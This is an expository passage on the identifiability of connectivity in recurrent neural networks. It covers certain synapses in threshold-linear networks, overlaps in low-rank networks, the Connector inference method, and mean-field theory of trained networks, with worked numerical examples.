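The projection argument shows how many weights are open but not whether a particular connection must exist. Biswas and Fitzgerald (2022), in *Geometric framework to predict structure from function in neural networks*, answer this question for recurrent networks of threshold-linear (ReLU) units. They specify every unit's steady firing rate under several input patterns, then find every set of weights that makes those rates fixed points of the network.

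Although the units in a recurrent network depend on each other's activity, each unit's incoming weights can be solved for separately at a steady state with known rates. Unit i's rate must equal its thresholded total input, which depends only on its own incoming weights and on rates that the experimenter has already specified. A network of D recurrent units therefore becomes D separate feedforward problems, each with one target unit and known input activities.

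For each pattern, let η be the target unit's total input, which is the sum of its incoming weights, each multiplied by the sending unit's rate. The values of η across patterns serve as new coordinates for the weights. Each coordinate is one of three types.

- Constrained: the target responds with a positive rate y, so η must equal y.
- Semiconstrained: the target is silent, so η can be zero or any negative number.
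- Unconstrained: the direction does not affect the target's input in any of the patterns, so the weights can take any value along it.

Suppose the experimenter specifies five independent patterns in the 100-unit network, and a unit responds in three of them. Its incoming weights then have three constrained, two semiconstrained and 95 unconstrained directions. The 95 unconstrained directions already follow from the projection argument. The threshold also leaves the weights free along half of each semiconstrained direction, because when the unit is silent, we know only that its total input was not positive.

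### An example with two inputs

Biswas and Fitzgerald illustrate the threshold's effect with two input neurons that connect to one target through weights w₁ and w₂. When the input activities are (1, 1), the target responds at rate 1. When they are (1, −1), it is silent. The weights must therefore satisfy

w₁ + w₂ = 1 and w₁ − w₂ ≤ 0

For a linear target, w₁ − w₂ would have to be zero, so both weights would be ½. With the threshold, the solutions form a half-line starting at (½, ½).

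| Total input in the silent pattern | w₁ | w₂ | Length of the weight vector, √(w₁² + w₂²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −3 | −1 | 2 | 2.24 |

The second weight is at least ½ in every solution, so the second input neuron must excite the target. The first weight can be positive, zero or negative. Someone who trained one network might report that the first neuron excites the target, even though another training run could produce a network in which it inhibits the target or has no connection to it.

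Large negative totals in the silent pattern require large weights, which may be biologically implausible. If the length of the weight vector must be less than 1, the first weight is also positive in every remaining solution, so 1 is the critical weight bound for that synapse. A bound below 1/√2 (about 0.71) would exclude every solution.

### Certain synapses

Biswas and Fitzgerald call a synapse certain if it is nonzero and has the same sign in every solution within the weight bound. They derive an exact test for orthonormal patterns, meaning that the lists of activities feeding the target have length 1 and are mutually perpendicular. Let L be the bound on the length of the target's list of incoming weights, and let y be the length of its list of responses across the patterns. A synapse is certain if

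y > L √[(s² + u²) / (c² + s² + u²)]

The three quantities on the right describe the neuron that sends the connection:

- c is the normalised correlation between its activity and the target's responses. If the synapse is certain, its sign is the sign of this correlation.
- u measures how much of its influence lies outside the specified patterns. It is large when the sending neuron is only weakly active in them.
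- s measures activity that should have driven the target, judging by the sign of the correlation, but coincided with silence. This leaves open how strongly negative the target's total input was.

In the two-input example, dividing the patterns by √2 makes them orthonormal and reduces y to 1/√2. For both synapses, c² is ½ and u is zero. The first input neuron's activity is positive in both patterns, but the target responds in only one, so s² is ½. The test then requires 1/√2 > L/√2, or L < 1, which matches the critical bound in the example. The second neuron's activity is negative in the silent pattern, so an excitatory synapse from it would help keep the target silent. Therefore s is zero, and the synapse is certain for any bound.

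Experimenters rarely know L for real neurons, so Biswas and Fitzgerald suggest ranking synapses from highest to lowest critical bound. The certain synapses will be at the top whatever the true bound is, so an anatomist could first check whether those connections exist. This ranking seems more useful than a single fitted matrix, which would give every synapse a value without indicating which values the activity required.

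They first checked the test without training, by randomly sampling weights for a small network with three input neurons and three recurrently connected ones. The critical response levels in the samples closely matched the formula. They then studied feedforward networks with 4 to 100 input neurons, where the target responded in one pattern for every four inputs. The number of certain synapses grew in proportion to network size, at about 16 per 100 synapses when there were as many patterns as inputs and 7 per 100 when there were half as many. In each configuration, the signs of the predicted synapses matched those in a trained solution. Matching one solution is a weak check, since a certain synapse must have the same sign in all of them.

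### How tolerated error changes the solution space

Measurements contain noise and training stops before the error reaches zero, so researchers usually accept weights that only approximately reproduce the responses. In a network with a threshold, even a small tolerance can abruptly change the shape of the set of solutions.

Suppose the target in the two-input example responds at 0.1 in the second pattern instead of being silent. The only exact solution is now w₁ = 0.55 and w₂ = 0.45. If the total error must stay below 0.1, the target has to respond at least slightly in both patterns, and the acceptable weights form a small disc around the exact solution. Both weights are positive throughout the disc. At an error of exactly 0.1, the target can be silent in the second pattern. This adds a half-line of solutions along which w₁ can be zero or negative, so the sign of the first synapse is no longer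 certain unless a weight bound excludes those solutions.

Biswas and Fitzgerald call these changes topological transitions. While the tolerance is small, the acceptable weights for a target that responds in many patterns form a ball in the constrained directions. A cylinder attaches to the ball once the tolerance reaches the target's weakest response. More cylinders appear as the tolerance reaches stronger responses, and they can merge once it is large enough for two responses to disappear together. A weak response close to the noise level is therefore particularly poor evidence about a synapse's sign.

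A linear fit would miss these transitions. In 102 random configurations of a feedforward network with six inputs, Biswas and Fitzgerald used gradient descent to find 100,000 weight settings at each response strength they tested. Solutions with opposite signs for the synapse in question never appeared above Biswas and Fitzgerald's theoretical limit, but they often appeared above the limits calculated by ignoring either the threshold or the transitions. Under those simpler calculations, the signs of some synapses would seem certain when they were not.

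The same geometry can stop training before it reaches the exact solution. If the target neuron in the example is silent in the second pattern when it should respond at 0.1, a small change to its weights leaves it silent, so that pattern contributes nothing to the gradient. Training then stops with an error of 0.1 once the response to the first pattern is correct. Depending on the starting weights, training can therefore lead either to the exact solution or to some point on the half-line.

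### The test in recurrent networks

In a recurrent network, an error in one unit's rate also changes the inputs to the others, so the theory's treatment of error is only approximate. Biswas and Fitzgerald tested it on a network with seven input neurons and four recurrent neurons, without self-connections, so each recurrent neuron had ten incoming synapses. They specified eight patterns and chose a target neuron that responded in three of them. They then used gradient descent to find about 4,500 networks that approximated the required fixed points with varying accuracy. For simplicity, they treated each network as feedforward during training, then simulated the full recurrent dynamics to measure the actual error.

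The trained weights extended far along the negative half of a semiconstrained direction and stayed close to the predicted value along a constrained one. As the theory predicted, the number of synapses whose signs were certain fell as the error grew. No network violated a sign prediction of the full theory, while the linear theory usually predicted the signs correctly, but not always. Several other random configurations gave qualitatively similar results.

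These results support the approximation in small networks, but they don't establish it for large ones. Gradient descent also samples solutions unevenly. It started from small weights here, so it may have missed solutions with large weights, which are the most likely to reverse a synapse's sign.

### Limits of the analysis

The theory applies to steady states, so it does not use information about how activity moves between them. It also assumes that the experimenter records every relevant neuron. The number of specified patterns can't exceed the number of inputs to each unit, and the exact test for whether a synapse is certain requires orthonormal patterns. Stimuli in real experiments often produce strongly correlated activity, for which Biswas and Fitzgerald provide only a conservative test that may miss some synapses that are certain.

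Their approach extends to other nonlinearities that have a threshold and rise steadily above it, and they expect saturation to produce semiconstrained directions too. The tanh function never becomes completely flat, but a total input of 3 gives a rate of 0.995 and a total input of 4 gives 0.999, so a measurement with 1 percent noise could barely distinguish them. The rate of a nearly saturated tanh unit therefore shows little more than that its total input was large.

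The solution space also includes networks whose fixed points are unstable. Such a network would stay at the specified rates if it started there exactly, but the slightest disturbance would drive it away. Excluding these networks would shrink the solution space and might make more synapses certain. However, stability depends on the whole weight matrix, so the problem could no longer be solved separately for each unit.

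## Low-rank networks: different wiring, the same few-dimensional dynamics

When activity spans only a few dimensions, matching every unit's activity still leaves most of the weights undetermined. Matching only the latent dynamics constrains the weights even less, and in a low-rank network one can calculate exactly how much freedom remains. A few numbers computed from the weights determine the latent dynamics, so any change to the weights that preserves those numbers also preserves the dynamics.

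Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017) introduced this framework in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*. They noticed that several established network designs, including Hopfield's model of memory, constrain only a few combinations of rows and columns in the connectivity matrix, without fixing the individual entries. They therefore studied networks whose connectivity is the sum of a random matrix and a low-rank one. In the simplest case, the low-rank part is uvᵀ/N, whose entry in row i and column j is uᵢvⱼ/N, where N is the number of units. The vector v determines which activity patterns drive the recurrent input, and u is the pattern that this input produces.

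In one of their examples, the network must respond to a "Go" stimulus and ignore a "Nogo" stimulus. They set u equal to the readout weights and v equal to the input pattern of the Go stimulus. The Go stimulus then produces activity along u, which the readout detects. The Nogo stimulus has an unrelated random pattern, almost perpendicular to v, so it produces hardly any activity along u. These choices do not specify the random matrix. A new random draw changes every connection in the network, but the readout averages over all N units, and its error falls as 1/√N.

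### Reducing N units to two variables

Ger and Barak drop the random part and study what remains. Their network has four vectors of N numbers each: the input weights m, the readout weights z, and the recurrent vectors u and v. With linear units, and time measured in units of τ, the equations are

dh/dt = −h + (1/N) u (vᵀh) + m x, with output y = (1/N) zᵀh

Since vᵀh is a single number, the recurrent input always points along u, and the external input always points along m. If the network starts at zero, its state can never leave the plane that contains these two directions, so

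h(t) = κₘ(t) m + κᵤ(t) u

Substituting this into the first equation and collecting the terms along m and u gives

dκₘ/dt = −κₘ + x

dκᵤ/dt = −κᵤ + σ(v,m) κₘ + σ(v,u) κᵤ

y = σ(z,m) κₘ + σ(z,u) κᵤ

Each σ is an overlap, the dot product of two vectors divided by N. The variable κₘ is a smoothed copy of the input. The overlap σ(v,m) sets how strongly κₘ drives the recurrent variable κᵤ, and σ(v,u) sets how strongly κᵤ sustains itself. The other two overlaps set how much each variable contributes to the output.

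The four vectors of a 1,000-unit network contain 4,000 numbers. Four overlaps between these vectors determine the network's latent motion and its output for every input, so the vectors can vary along 3,996 dimensions without changing either.

The output alone reveals even less. After a brief input pulse of size 1, it is

y(t) = [σ(z,m) − p] e^(−t) + p e^(−(1−σ(v,u))t), where p = σ(z,u) σ(v,m) / σ(v,u)

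Since σ(z,u) and σ(v,m) appear only as a product, doubling one and halving the other rescales κᵤ without changing the output.

### Two circuits with the same overlaps

Two networks of two units each show what this means for a circuit diagram.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| u | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| v | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) |
| m | (1, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| z | (1, 1) | (1, 2) |
| W = uvᵀ/2 | rows (0.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25) | rows (0.5, 1) and (0, 0) |

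In both networks, σ(z,m) is 0.5, σ(z,u) is 1, σ(v,m) is 0.25 and σ(v,u) is 0.5. For instance, σ(z,m) is (1×1 + 1×0)/2 in network 1 and (1×(−1) + 2×1)/2 in network 2. Yet network 1 is fully reciprocal, with four equal connections, while in network 2, unit 2 drives unit 1 but receives no recurrent input.

After a pulse of size 1, the networks behave as follows.

| Time | κₘ, both networks | κᵤ, both networks | Output, both networks | Units 1 and 2, network 1 | Units 1 and 2, network 2 |
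|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00, 0.00 | −1.00, 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.49, 0.12 | −0.13, 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.25, 0.12 | 0.10, 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08, 0.06 | 0.10, 0.02 |

The two networks have the same latent variables and output at every moment, but their individual units behave differently. Unit 1 starts high and fades in network 1, whereas in network 2 it starts negative and changes sign. An observer could therefore tell the networks apart by recording individual units, but not from the output or the latent variables alone.

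Albertini and Sontag's uniqueness theorem does not cover linear networks, so the pair does not conflict with it. Multiplying the state of network 1 by the matrix with rows (−1, 3) and (1, −1) gives the state of network 2, so the two are the same linear system in different bases. Their outputs no longer match if each unit's activity passes through tanh before reaching the other units and the readout. In that case, one time constant after a pulse of size 3, the output is about 0.51 in network 1 and 0.47 in network 2.

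### Overlaps that affect only learning

The four vectors m, u, v and z have ten overlaps, counting each vector's overlap with itself (its squared length divided by N). Ger and Barak call the four overlaps that determine the output "loss-visible" and the other six "loss-invisible". The loss-invisible overlaps are σ(m,u), σ(z,v) and the four self-overlaps. They don't affect a linear network's current output, but they do affect how the network changes when training resumes.

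The reason is that gradient descent adjusts the vectors and changes the overlaps only as a consequence. A small step in v changes σ(v,u) a lot if u is long and hardly at all if u is short. Let g(v,u) be the slope of the loss with respect to σ(v,u), and similarly for the other visible overlaps. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the rate of change of σ(v,u) is proportional to

−[ (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²) g(v,u) + σ(m,u) g(v,m) + σ(z,v) g(z,u) ]

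where ‖u‖² and ‖v‖² are the scaled squared lengths. Networks with the same visible overlaps have the same slopes, but every multiplier in this expression is an invisible overlap. In the worked pair, the three multipliers are 1.25, 0.5 and 0.5 for network 1, and 2.625, −1 and 1.25 for network 2.

Both networks respond to a pulse of size 1 with 0.5e^(−0.5t). Suppose we train them on long trials to make the response fade more slowly, as 0.5e^(−0.4t). σ(z,m) sets the immediate size of the response, and σ(v,u) sets its persistence. According to Ger and Barak's equations, the two at first grow almost equally fast in network 1, but in network 2 σ(z,m) grows more than five times as fast as σ(v,u). The networks' outputs, which were identical for every input, therefore begin to differ as soon as training starts.

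Ger and Barak showed the same effect in their pair of matched rank-one networks, which shared all four visible overlaps and remained indistinguishable under input noise. When both were trained on a filter task like the one above, one network's loss plateaued before it fell, while the other's did not. Ten equations, one per overlap, accurately reproduced both learning curves.

Adding input noise does not distinguish the two networks, because the noise enters through m and the networks respond identically to any input that does. Stimulating units one at a time can reveal the difference. In the worked pair, a pulse to unit 1 alone spreads to unit 2 in network 1 but not in network 2.

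Ger and Barak suggest using learning in this way on biological circuits too, since it requires no surgical or optical intervention. If two circuits were known to behave identically beforehand and to learn by the same rule, different learning curves would be evidence of different wiring, but they would give little information about how the wiring differs. The curves depend on the weights only through ten numbers, so two 1,000-unit networks that share all ten learn identically, however different their matrices. The calculation also assumes gradient descent, and nobody knows how closely synaptic plasticity resembles it.

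### When hidden overlaps record past training

Since invisible overlaps can change without affecting performance, they might preserve a trace of what a network learned earlier. Ger and Barak tested this by training a 500-unit linear network on a filter with decay rate 0.2, then on one with decay rate 0.4, and then on the first again. With ordinary gradient descent, all ten overlaps returned exactly to the values they had after the first round, leaving no trace of the training on the second filter.

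They trace this to a conservation law. For a linear rank-one network, very small gradient steps never change the matrix

zzᵀ + vvᵀ − mmᵀ − uuᵀ

The starting weights permanently fix this matrix. In the filter task, this constraint prevents the invisible overlaps from changing independently of the visible ones, so they must return when the visible ones do.

Other learning rules break the conservation law. When Ger and Barak added random noise to the target outputs, the invisible overlaps drifted steadily and the squared length of u shrank, while performance stayed about the same. Two of the visible overlaps, σ(z,u) and σ(v,m), also drifted and approached each other. This is possible because the task constrains only their product. Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, also left the invisible overlaps at new values after retraining. Whether a linear network's weights reflect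 its history therefore depends on the learning rule.

Nonlinear units change which overlaps are visible. Ger and Barak replaced the linear units with units that follow the error function, an S-shaped curve similar to tanh. In a very large network whose vector entries follow a joint Gaussian distribution, the recurrent input and the output keep the same form as before, except that both are multiplied by the average slope of the curve across units:

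average slope = 1/√(1 + πΔ/2), where Δ = ‖m‖²κₘ² + ‖u‖²κᵤ² + 2σ(m,u)κₘκᵤ

Δ is the average squared current into a unit. When Δ is near zero, the slope is 1 and the network is effectively linear. When Δ is 1, the slope is about 0.62. Three overlaps that were invisible in the linear network now appear in the equations of motion through Δ, which brings the number of visible overlaps to seven. The other three, σ(z,v) and the squared lengths of v and z, remain invisible. The conservation law no longer holds.

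Ger and Barak then simulated ten pairs of nonlinear twins with identical starting overlaps. One twin first learned a flip-flop task and the other learned to integrate noisy evidence, then both learned to imitate the same teacher network. A simple classifier could identify each network's first task from either the visible or the invisible set of final overlaps, but the visible set was informative only because training had not converged perfectly. After Ger and Barak added a little noise to the overlaps, the classifier's accuracy on the visible set fell to chance, but it could still identify the first task from the invisible set.

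This test used only 20 networks, with four held out at a time. It also simulated the overlap equations instead of full networks, so the Gaussian assumption held automatically. That assumption can fail in full networks. The equations closely matched a 1,000-unit network learning the flip-flop task with a learning rate of 0.05, but not with a rate of 0.5 or with Adam, both of which pushed the vector entries away from a Gaussian distribution.

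### Why only an average matters in a large network

The overlaps suffice for nonlinear networks only if the vector entries are Gaussian. Kim and colleagues drop that assumption and ask what can be inferred about the whole distribution of weights from neural activity. They treat each unit as a random draw of four quantities: how strongly the latent variable drives unit i (uᵢ), how strongly unit i drives the latent variable (vᵢ), the unit's input weight (mᵢ), and its bias (bᵢ). With several latent variables, uᵢ and vᵢ each have one entry per variable. They find three sources of ambiguity in inferring the joint distribution of these quantities.

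One ambiguity is the choice of units and axes for the latent variables. Doubling κ, halving every uᵢ and doubling every vᵢ changes the distribution, but every unit's activity stays the same. This ambiguity doesn't affect the wiring either, because the connectivity matrix depends on the products uᵢvⱼ. If the input never changes, however, its effect also can't be separated from that of a bias.

The distribution of u, m and b is another possible source of non-uniqueness. Given recordings from enough neurons, activity determines this distribution as long as the latent variables and inputs vary along all their dimensions and no weighted combination of them stays constant. The recordings must be of individual units, because the latent dynamics alone may not distinguish one distribution from another. Kim and colleagues took a network with four attractors, in which the values of u formed four distinct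 groups, and found another distribution, with a single broad peak in u, that produced nearly the same latent dynamics.

The remaining ambiguity concerns v, and no amount of data on the activity of a very large network removes it. With one latent variable and no input or bias, the latent dynamics are

dκ/dt = −κ + (1/N) Σ vᵢ φ(uᵢκ)

Units with the same uᵢ always fire at the same rate, so the sum depends only on the average v among them. With inputs and biases, the average is over units that share the same u, m and b. This is the conditional mean of v. The spread and shape of v's distribution around this mean have no effect on the dynamics.

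Suppose 1,000 tanh units all have u = 1. In an all-excitatory network, every unit has v = 2, so every connection is 0.002. In a mixed network, half the units have v = 5 and excite their targets with weight 0.005, while the other half have v = −1 and inhibit their targets with weight −0.001. The average v is 2 in both networks, so both follow dκ/dt = −κ + 2 tanh(κ), with stable states near κ = 1.92 and κ = −1.92. If both start from the same state, even their individual units have identical activity.

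Silencing half of the neurons would reveal the difference in wiring. Silencing the inhibitory half of the mixed network would raise the latent variable from 1.92 to about 2.46, whereas silencing half of the all-excitatory network would make its activity fade to zero.

These two networks match exactly because all their units have the same incoming weights. Albertini and Sontag's theorem excludes such redundant units. In a more realistic network, no two units have exactly the same u, so the match is only approximate. If the values of v scatter randomly around their conditional mean with a standard deviation of 1, the resulting error in the latent update is at most about 0.03 for 1,000 tanh units and 0.003 for 100,000. The theorem concerns exact input-output maps, so in principle even a tiny difference distinguishes two finite networks. As the networks grow, the difference between their maps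 shrinks towards zero, even though their weight distributions remain just as different.

Small errors matter more for some dynamics than for others. A ring attractor, for example, is a closed loop of resting states, and a slight imbalance makes the state drift along it. In Kim and colleagues' 1,000-unit simulation, such imbalances made the ring only approximate.

### The Connector method

Fitting a low-rank network to recordings gives a specific value of v for every unit, but the activity constrains only the conditional mean of v. The rest of each fitted value comes from the random starting weights and the training settings. Kim and colleagues designed a four-step method called Connector to separate these two parts.

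1. Fit a low-rank network to the recorded activity by an existing method, and keep the latent trajectories and the fitted values of u, m and b.
2. Learn the joint distribution of u, m and b across units, using a continuous normalizing flow, a neural network that gradually transforms simple Gaussian noise into samples from a complicated distribution. This allows one to draw as many new units as needed, including more than the experimenter recorded.
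3. For the new units, calculate the values of v that reproduce the latent motion, using a regression that penalises large values. In a large sample, these values approximate the conditional mean.
4. Add Gaussian noise with a chosen covariance S to each value of v.

The last step follows the principle of maximum entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. The principle is to choose the most spread-out distribution that satisfies the known constraints, because it adds the fewest assumptions. If the mean and covariance are fixed, and v can take any value, that distribution is Gaussian.

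### Tests on known networks and rat cortex

Kim and colleagues first applied Connector to a simulated rank-two network with four attractors. It had 1,000 units in four equal groups, which they describe as cell types. An existing fitting method called LINT recovered the four attractors and the distribution of u, but not the distribution of v. Eight LINT fits with different starting weights and training settings had nearly identical dynamics, but their values of v were distributed differently. Standard clustering methods applied to one of these fits did not reveal the original network's four cell types.

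Connector started from LINT's latent trajectories and its values of u. With the covariance S set to its true value, it accurately recovered the joint distribution of u and v, and clustering then found the four cell types. Silencing one type in the original network reduced its four attractors to roughly two. Silencing a type that Connector found had a similar effect, but silencing a cluster from the LINT fit did not.

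The method also recovered the weight distributions of simulated networks with two attractors, a limit cycle and an approximate ring attractor. For a network trained on a context-dependent decision task, the distribution with S equal to the identity matrix approximately matched the true one. These results confirm the analysis of the conditional mean, and the silencing test shows that the recovered groups have causal roles in the simulated circuit. But in the four-attractor network, Kim and colleagues gave the method the correct covariance, which an experimenter would not know.

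For a test on real data, Kim and colleagues used recordings of 240 neurons in a rat's frontal cortex. The rat listened to clicks from two speakers and turned towards the side with more clicks. Fitting a low-rank network directly to the spikes was difficult, so they first fitted a more flexible model of the latent dynamics, then trained a low-rank network to reproduce that model's dynamics without input. They inferred a weight distribution from this network and drew 5,000 units from that distribution.

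The new network's latent dynamics were nearly identical to those of the flexible model. The inferred distribution was far from Gaussian, with several peaks, skew and heavy tails, and it contained at least two clusters. The clusters' relative contributions to the dynamics varied across the latent space, changing around the points where the average trajectory turned. Earlier work on the task had associated these turns with the rat's commitment to a choice. When Kim and colleagues clustered the weights of the fitted network directly, the groups did not divide the space in this way.

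Nobody knows the wiring between those 240 neurons, so this result can't show that Connector recovered it. Kim and colleagues do not interpret the clusters as distinct classes of decision neurons, but offer them as a source of hypotheses for experiments.

### Maximum entropy is a choice

A brain's connectivity need not follow the maximum-entropy distribution, even if that distribution is the most cautious description of the evidence. In the example above, the all-excitatory and mixed networks produce the same activity, and neither has a Gaussian distribution of v. Connector would replace both distributions with a Gaussian centred on 2, which would fairly summarise what was learned from the activity but misdescribe both circuits.

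The covariance is a more serious difficulty. Kim and colleagues state that neural activity and inputs do not determine it, so the user has to set it. The maximum-entropy principle cannot set it either, because the entropy of a Gaussian grows without limit as its covariance increases. Groups of units look sharply separated when the covariance is small and blur together when it is large. In their main analysis of the rat data, Kim and colleagues set the covariance to zero, so each unit's v was its estimated conditional mean and maximum entropy had no role. They repeated the analysis with noise 1.5 times as large as the standard deviation of those means, and the two clusters divided the latent space in a similar way. This makes it less likely that the division was an artefact of the zero covariance.

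The regression in the third step involves a further choice. Two tanh units with u = 1 and u = −1 and no input or bias always have opposite rates, so adding the same amount to both of their values of v leaves the latent dynamics unchanged. The penalty on large weights sets this shared amount to zero. This is a reasonable convention, but again the activity does not require it, so even the conditional mean can be partly a matter of convention.

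Eight LINT fits suggested different structures in v, and a researcher might have reported any one of them as a finding. Connector, by contrast, gave consistent estimates of the conditional mean and made the remaining assumption explicit in S. Features that appear across a wide range of covariances are better candidates for real structure than features of one fitted matrix.

Kim and colleagues suggest that biological constraints or causal perturbations could help determine the covariance. One such constraint is Dale's law, under which each neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits them all. This constraint would not always be enough, since the all-excitatory and mixed networks both obey it, but silencing half the units would distinguish them.

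## Theory of large trained networks: shared population dynamics, random individual weights

Because many weight matrices can perform a task equally well, the one that a network ends up with depends on how it was trained.

Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, analyze a simple task that networks can solve in different ways. A linear network receives a pulse and must output the pulse's size after a delay, and its output at other times doesn't matter. A network of 100 units has 10,200 weights, and the task imposes a single equation on them. For delays of at least one time constant, the solution with the smallest weights is a rank-one matrix that holds the pulse in a single persistent pattern of activity. Solutions with the least activity have high rank and resemble a feedforward chain, which amplifies the pulse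 in time for the readout. Gradient descent from small starting weights finds something close to the rank-one solution, so a researcher who only trained networks this way might wrongly conclude that the task requires a persistent pattern.

Noise in the units' activity can narrow the set of equally good networks. *A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) shows that if the units of a linear network receive noise with covariance S, a change of basis T affects the output noise as if S had become TSTᵀ. Networks that were equally good without noise now differ in accuracy, and training favours the less noisy directions. But if the noise is equally strong in every direction, TSTᵀ equals S for any rotation T, so rotated networks still perform equally well.

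### A distribution over solutions

Clark and colleagues describe the whole family of solutions that a particular training procedure can reach. At each step, the weights move down the gradient of an energy E and also receive a small random kick. The energy is

E(Θ) = (Nγ²/2) × (mean squared error) + ‖Θ‖²/(2β)

Θ stands for all the recurrent, input and readout weights, and ‖Θ‖² is the sum of their squares. The second term is a form of weight decay. A larger β means smaller kicks. γ is the feature learning strength, explained below.

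The kicks keep the weights from ever settling at one point. After enough training, the probability of a particular setting of the weights is proportional to exp(−βE), the Gibbs distribution. Here βE is the error multiplied by β, plus ½‖Θ‖², because β cancels out of the weight term. As β grows, settings with errors become vanishingly unlikely, but the relative probabilities of error-free settings stay the same. Many solutions therefore remain even when performance is perfect, with probabilities proportional to exp(−‖Θ‖²/2).

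For example, suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and performs perfectly whenever a + b = 1. In the limit of large β, a has a mean of ½ and a standard deviation of about 0.71. It is negative in about 24 percent of solutions, even though every solution has zero error.

### What γ controls

In Clark and colleagues' networks, the recurrent weights are random numbers of typical size 1 before training, multiplied by g/√N. The gain g sets the overall strength of the recurrence. The output is

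y(t) = (1/(γN)) Σ Vᵢφᵢ(t)

where Vᵢ is unit i's readout weight and φᵢ is its firing rate. To produce an output of 1, the average product of readout weight and rate must equal γ.

Suppose a network has 2,500 units, and its readout weights and rates have typical size 1. If the weights and rates are unrelated, their average product is only about 1/√2500, or 0.02. That is enough when γ is 0.01, so random activity can produce the output with slight adjustments to the readout. When γ is 0.5, the average product must be 25 times as large, so training has to reorganise the recurrent weights to make the units' activity follow the task.

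As γ approaches zero, the recurrent weights stay random and training effectively changes only the readout, as in a reservoir network. Machine learning researchers call training "lazy" when γ is small and "rich" when it is large. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the same effect in finite-width networks, where scaling the output down promotes rich training and scaling it up promotes lazy training.

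Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues had earlier used the size of the readout weights as a similar control in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*. Dynamics were similar across networks with small readout weights, which correspond to large γ, and more varied across networks with large ones, although the difference depended strongly on the task.

### From thousands of units to one function

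The theory describes a population by its temporal correlation function,

C(t,t′) = (1/N) Σ φᵢ(t)φᵢ(t′)

which measures how similar the population's activity is at two times. For example, suppose every unit's rate follows a cosine wave with its own random phase. In a large network, C(t,t′) is close to ½cos(t − t′) whatever the individual phases are. With 2,500 units, the typical deviation is at most about 0.007.

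For a random network before training, the calculation has three steps.

1. Each unit adds up thousands of small recurrent inputs, so its total input is approximately a Gaussian random signal. The covariance of this signal between times t and t′ is g²C(t,t′), plus a contribution from external inputs.
2. The unit smooths the signal over its time constant and passes it through tanh, which gives its firing rate.
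3. Averaging φ(t)φ(t′) over many such units must give back the C(t,t′) used in step 1. This requirement determines C.

Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers developed this theory in 1988. One can also express it as a minimisation problem, in which C minimises a quantity called the action. Clark and colleagues show that training adds one term to the action when β is very large:

S(C) = S_random(C) + (γ²/2) tr(C⁻¹C_y)

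Here C_y is the temporal correlation function of the target output, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term favours the unstructured, high-dimensional activity of a random network, while the second favours activity that contains the target's temporal patterns.

Among all readout weights that reproduce the target exactly, the smallest sum of squares is Nγ² tr(C⁻¹C_y). The second term is half this minimum, divided by the number of units. Since the Gibbs distribution favours small weights, it favours activity from which small readout weights can produce the target.

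Suppose the target consists of one temporal pattern with power 1. Then tr(C⁻¹C_y) is 100 if the activity has power 0.01 in that pattern, and 2 if it has power 0.5. Raising the activity's power from 0.01 to 0.5 therefore lowers the action's second term from 0.5 to 0.01 when γ is 0.1, and from 50 to 1 when γ is 1. At large γ, this reduction can outweigh the penalty for departing from random activity.

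As the network grows, C settles to one predictable function for each task and choice of g and γ. The individual units remain random, because each is an independent draw from a shared distribution of responses. When γ is near zero, the input signals are Gaussian. When γ is larger, the theory multiplies the probability of each possible signal by

exp(½ ∫∫ φ(t) Ĉ(t,t′) φ(t′) dt dt′)

where φ(t) is the rate that the signal produces and Ĉ is a function obtained from the action. Units whose responses help with the task become more common, and the distribution is no longer Gaussian.

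In *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs*, Bauer, Fischer and colleagues (2026) developed a closely related theory. They trained networks to produce a sine wave and found that the measured correlations approached the theory's prediction as network size increased.

### The same population dynamics without shared weights

C contains the dot product between the population's states at every pair of times. If two networks have the same C, their trajectories have the same shape and differ only by a rotation or reflection of the state space. But the individual units are drawn independently in each network, and no renumbering would match all of them across the two networks.

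The weights have even less in common. According to Clark and colleagues, in a network of N units with gain g, the random part of each recurrent weight has a typical size of g/√N, whereas training changes the weight by an amount of order 1/N. These small changes matter because they are coordinated. With 2,500 units and a gain of 1, the random part is about 0.02 and the trained change about 0.0004.

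Suppose each unit has a random label of +1 or −1. Training adds 0.0008 to every weight between units with the same label and subtracts 0.0008 from the others. If the units' activity matches their labels, the changes to a unit's 2,500 incoming weights together add twice its own activity to its input. This gives the weight matrix an eigenvalue of about 2, while the random part's eigenvalues stay within a disc of radius 1. Even if two networks had the same labels, the correlation between their weight matrices would be only about 0.0016.

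In such a network, the largest weights are almost entirely due to chance, and the learned structure is visible only across many weights together. This is a serious problem for anyone who tries to infer a circuit from the largest weights.

The same non-uniqueness appears within a single network if noisy training continues. Its weights and the responses of its individual units keep changing, while its output and C stay nearly constant. Clark and colleagues compare this to representational drift, in which neurons' responses change over days or weeks while an animal's performance remains stable.

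### From chaotic activity to a stable rhythm

Networks with different values of γ can also fit the same training data but have different population dynamics. Clark and colleagues trained networks of 2,500 units to produce one cycle of a two-dimensional sine wave over ten time constants without input. They trained ten networks at each setting and then let them run for another 40 time constants. They used gains above 1, at which the untrained networks were chaotic, meaning that small differences in activity grew and the activity never repeated.

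| | Small γ | Large γ |
|---|---|---|
| Error during the trained cycle | Low | Low, and somewhat smaller |
| Activity after training | Chaotic | A repeating limit cycle |
| Output after the trained cycle | Loses the rhythm | Continues the rhythm |
| Eigenvalues of the recurrent weights | A disc of radius g | A disc and a complex pair outside it |
| Individual units | Irregular, varied responses | Similar waves with different phases |

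The transition occurred at a critical value of γ, which was higher for networks with stronger recurrence. Clark and colleagues identified the transition by checking whether the population's activity returned exactly to an earlier state. The theory accurately predicted the critical values and the correlation functions.

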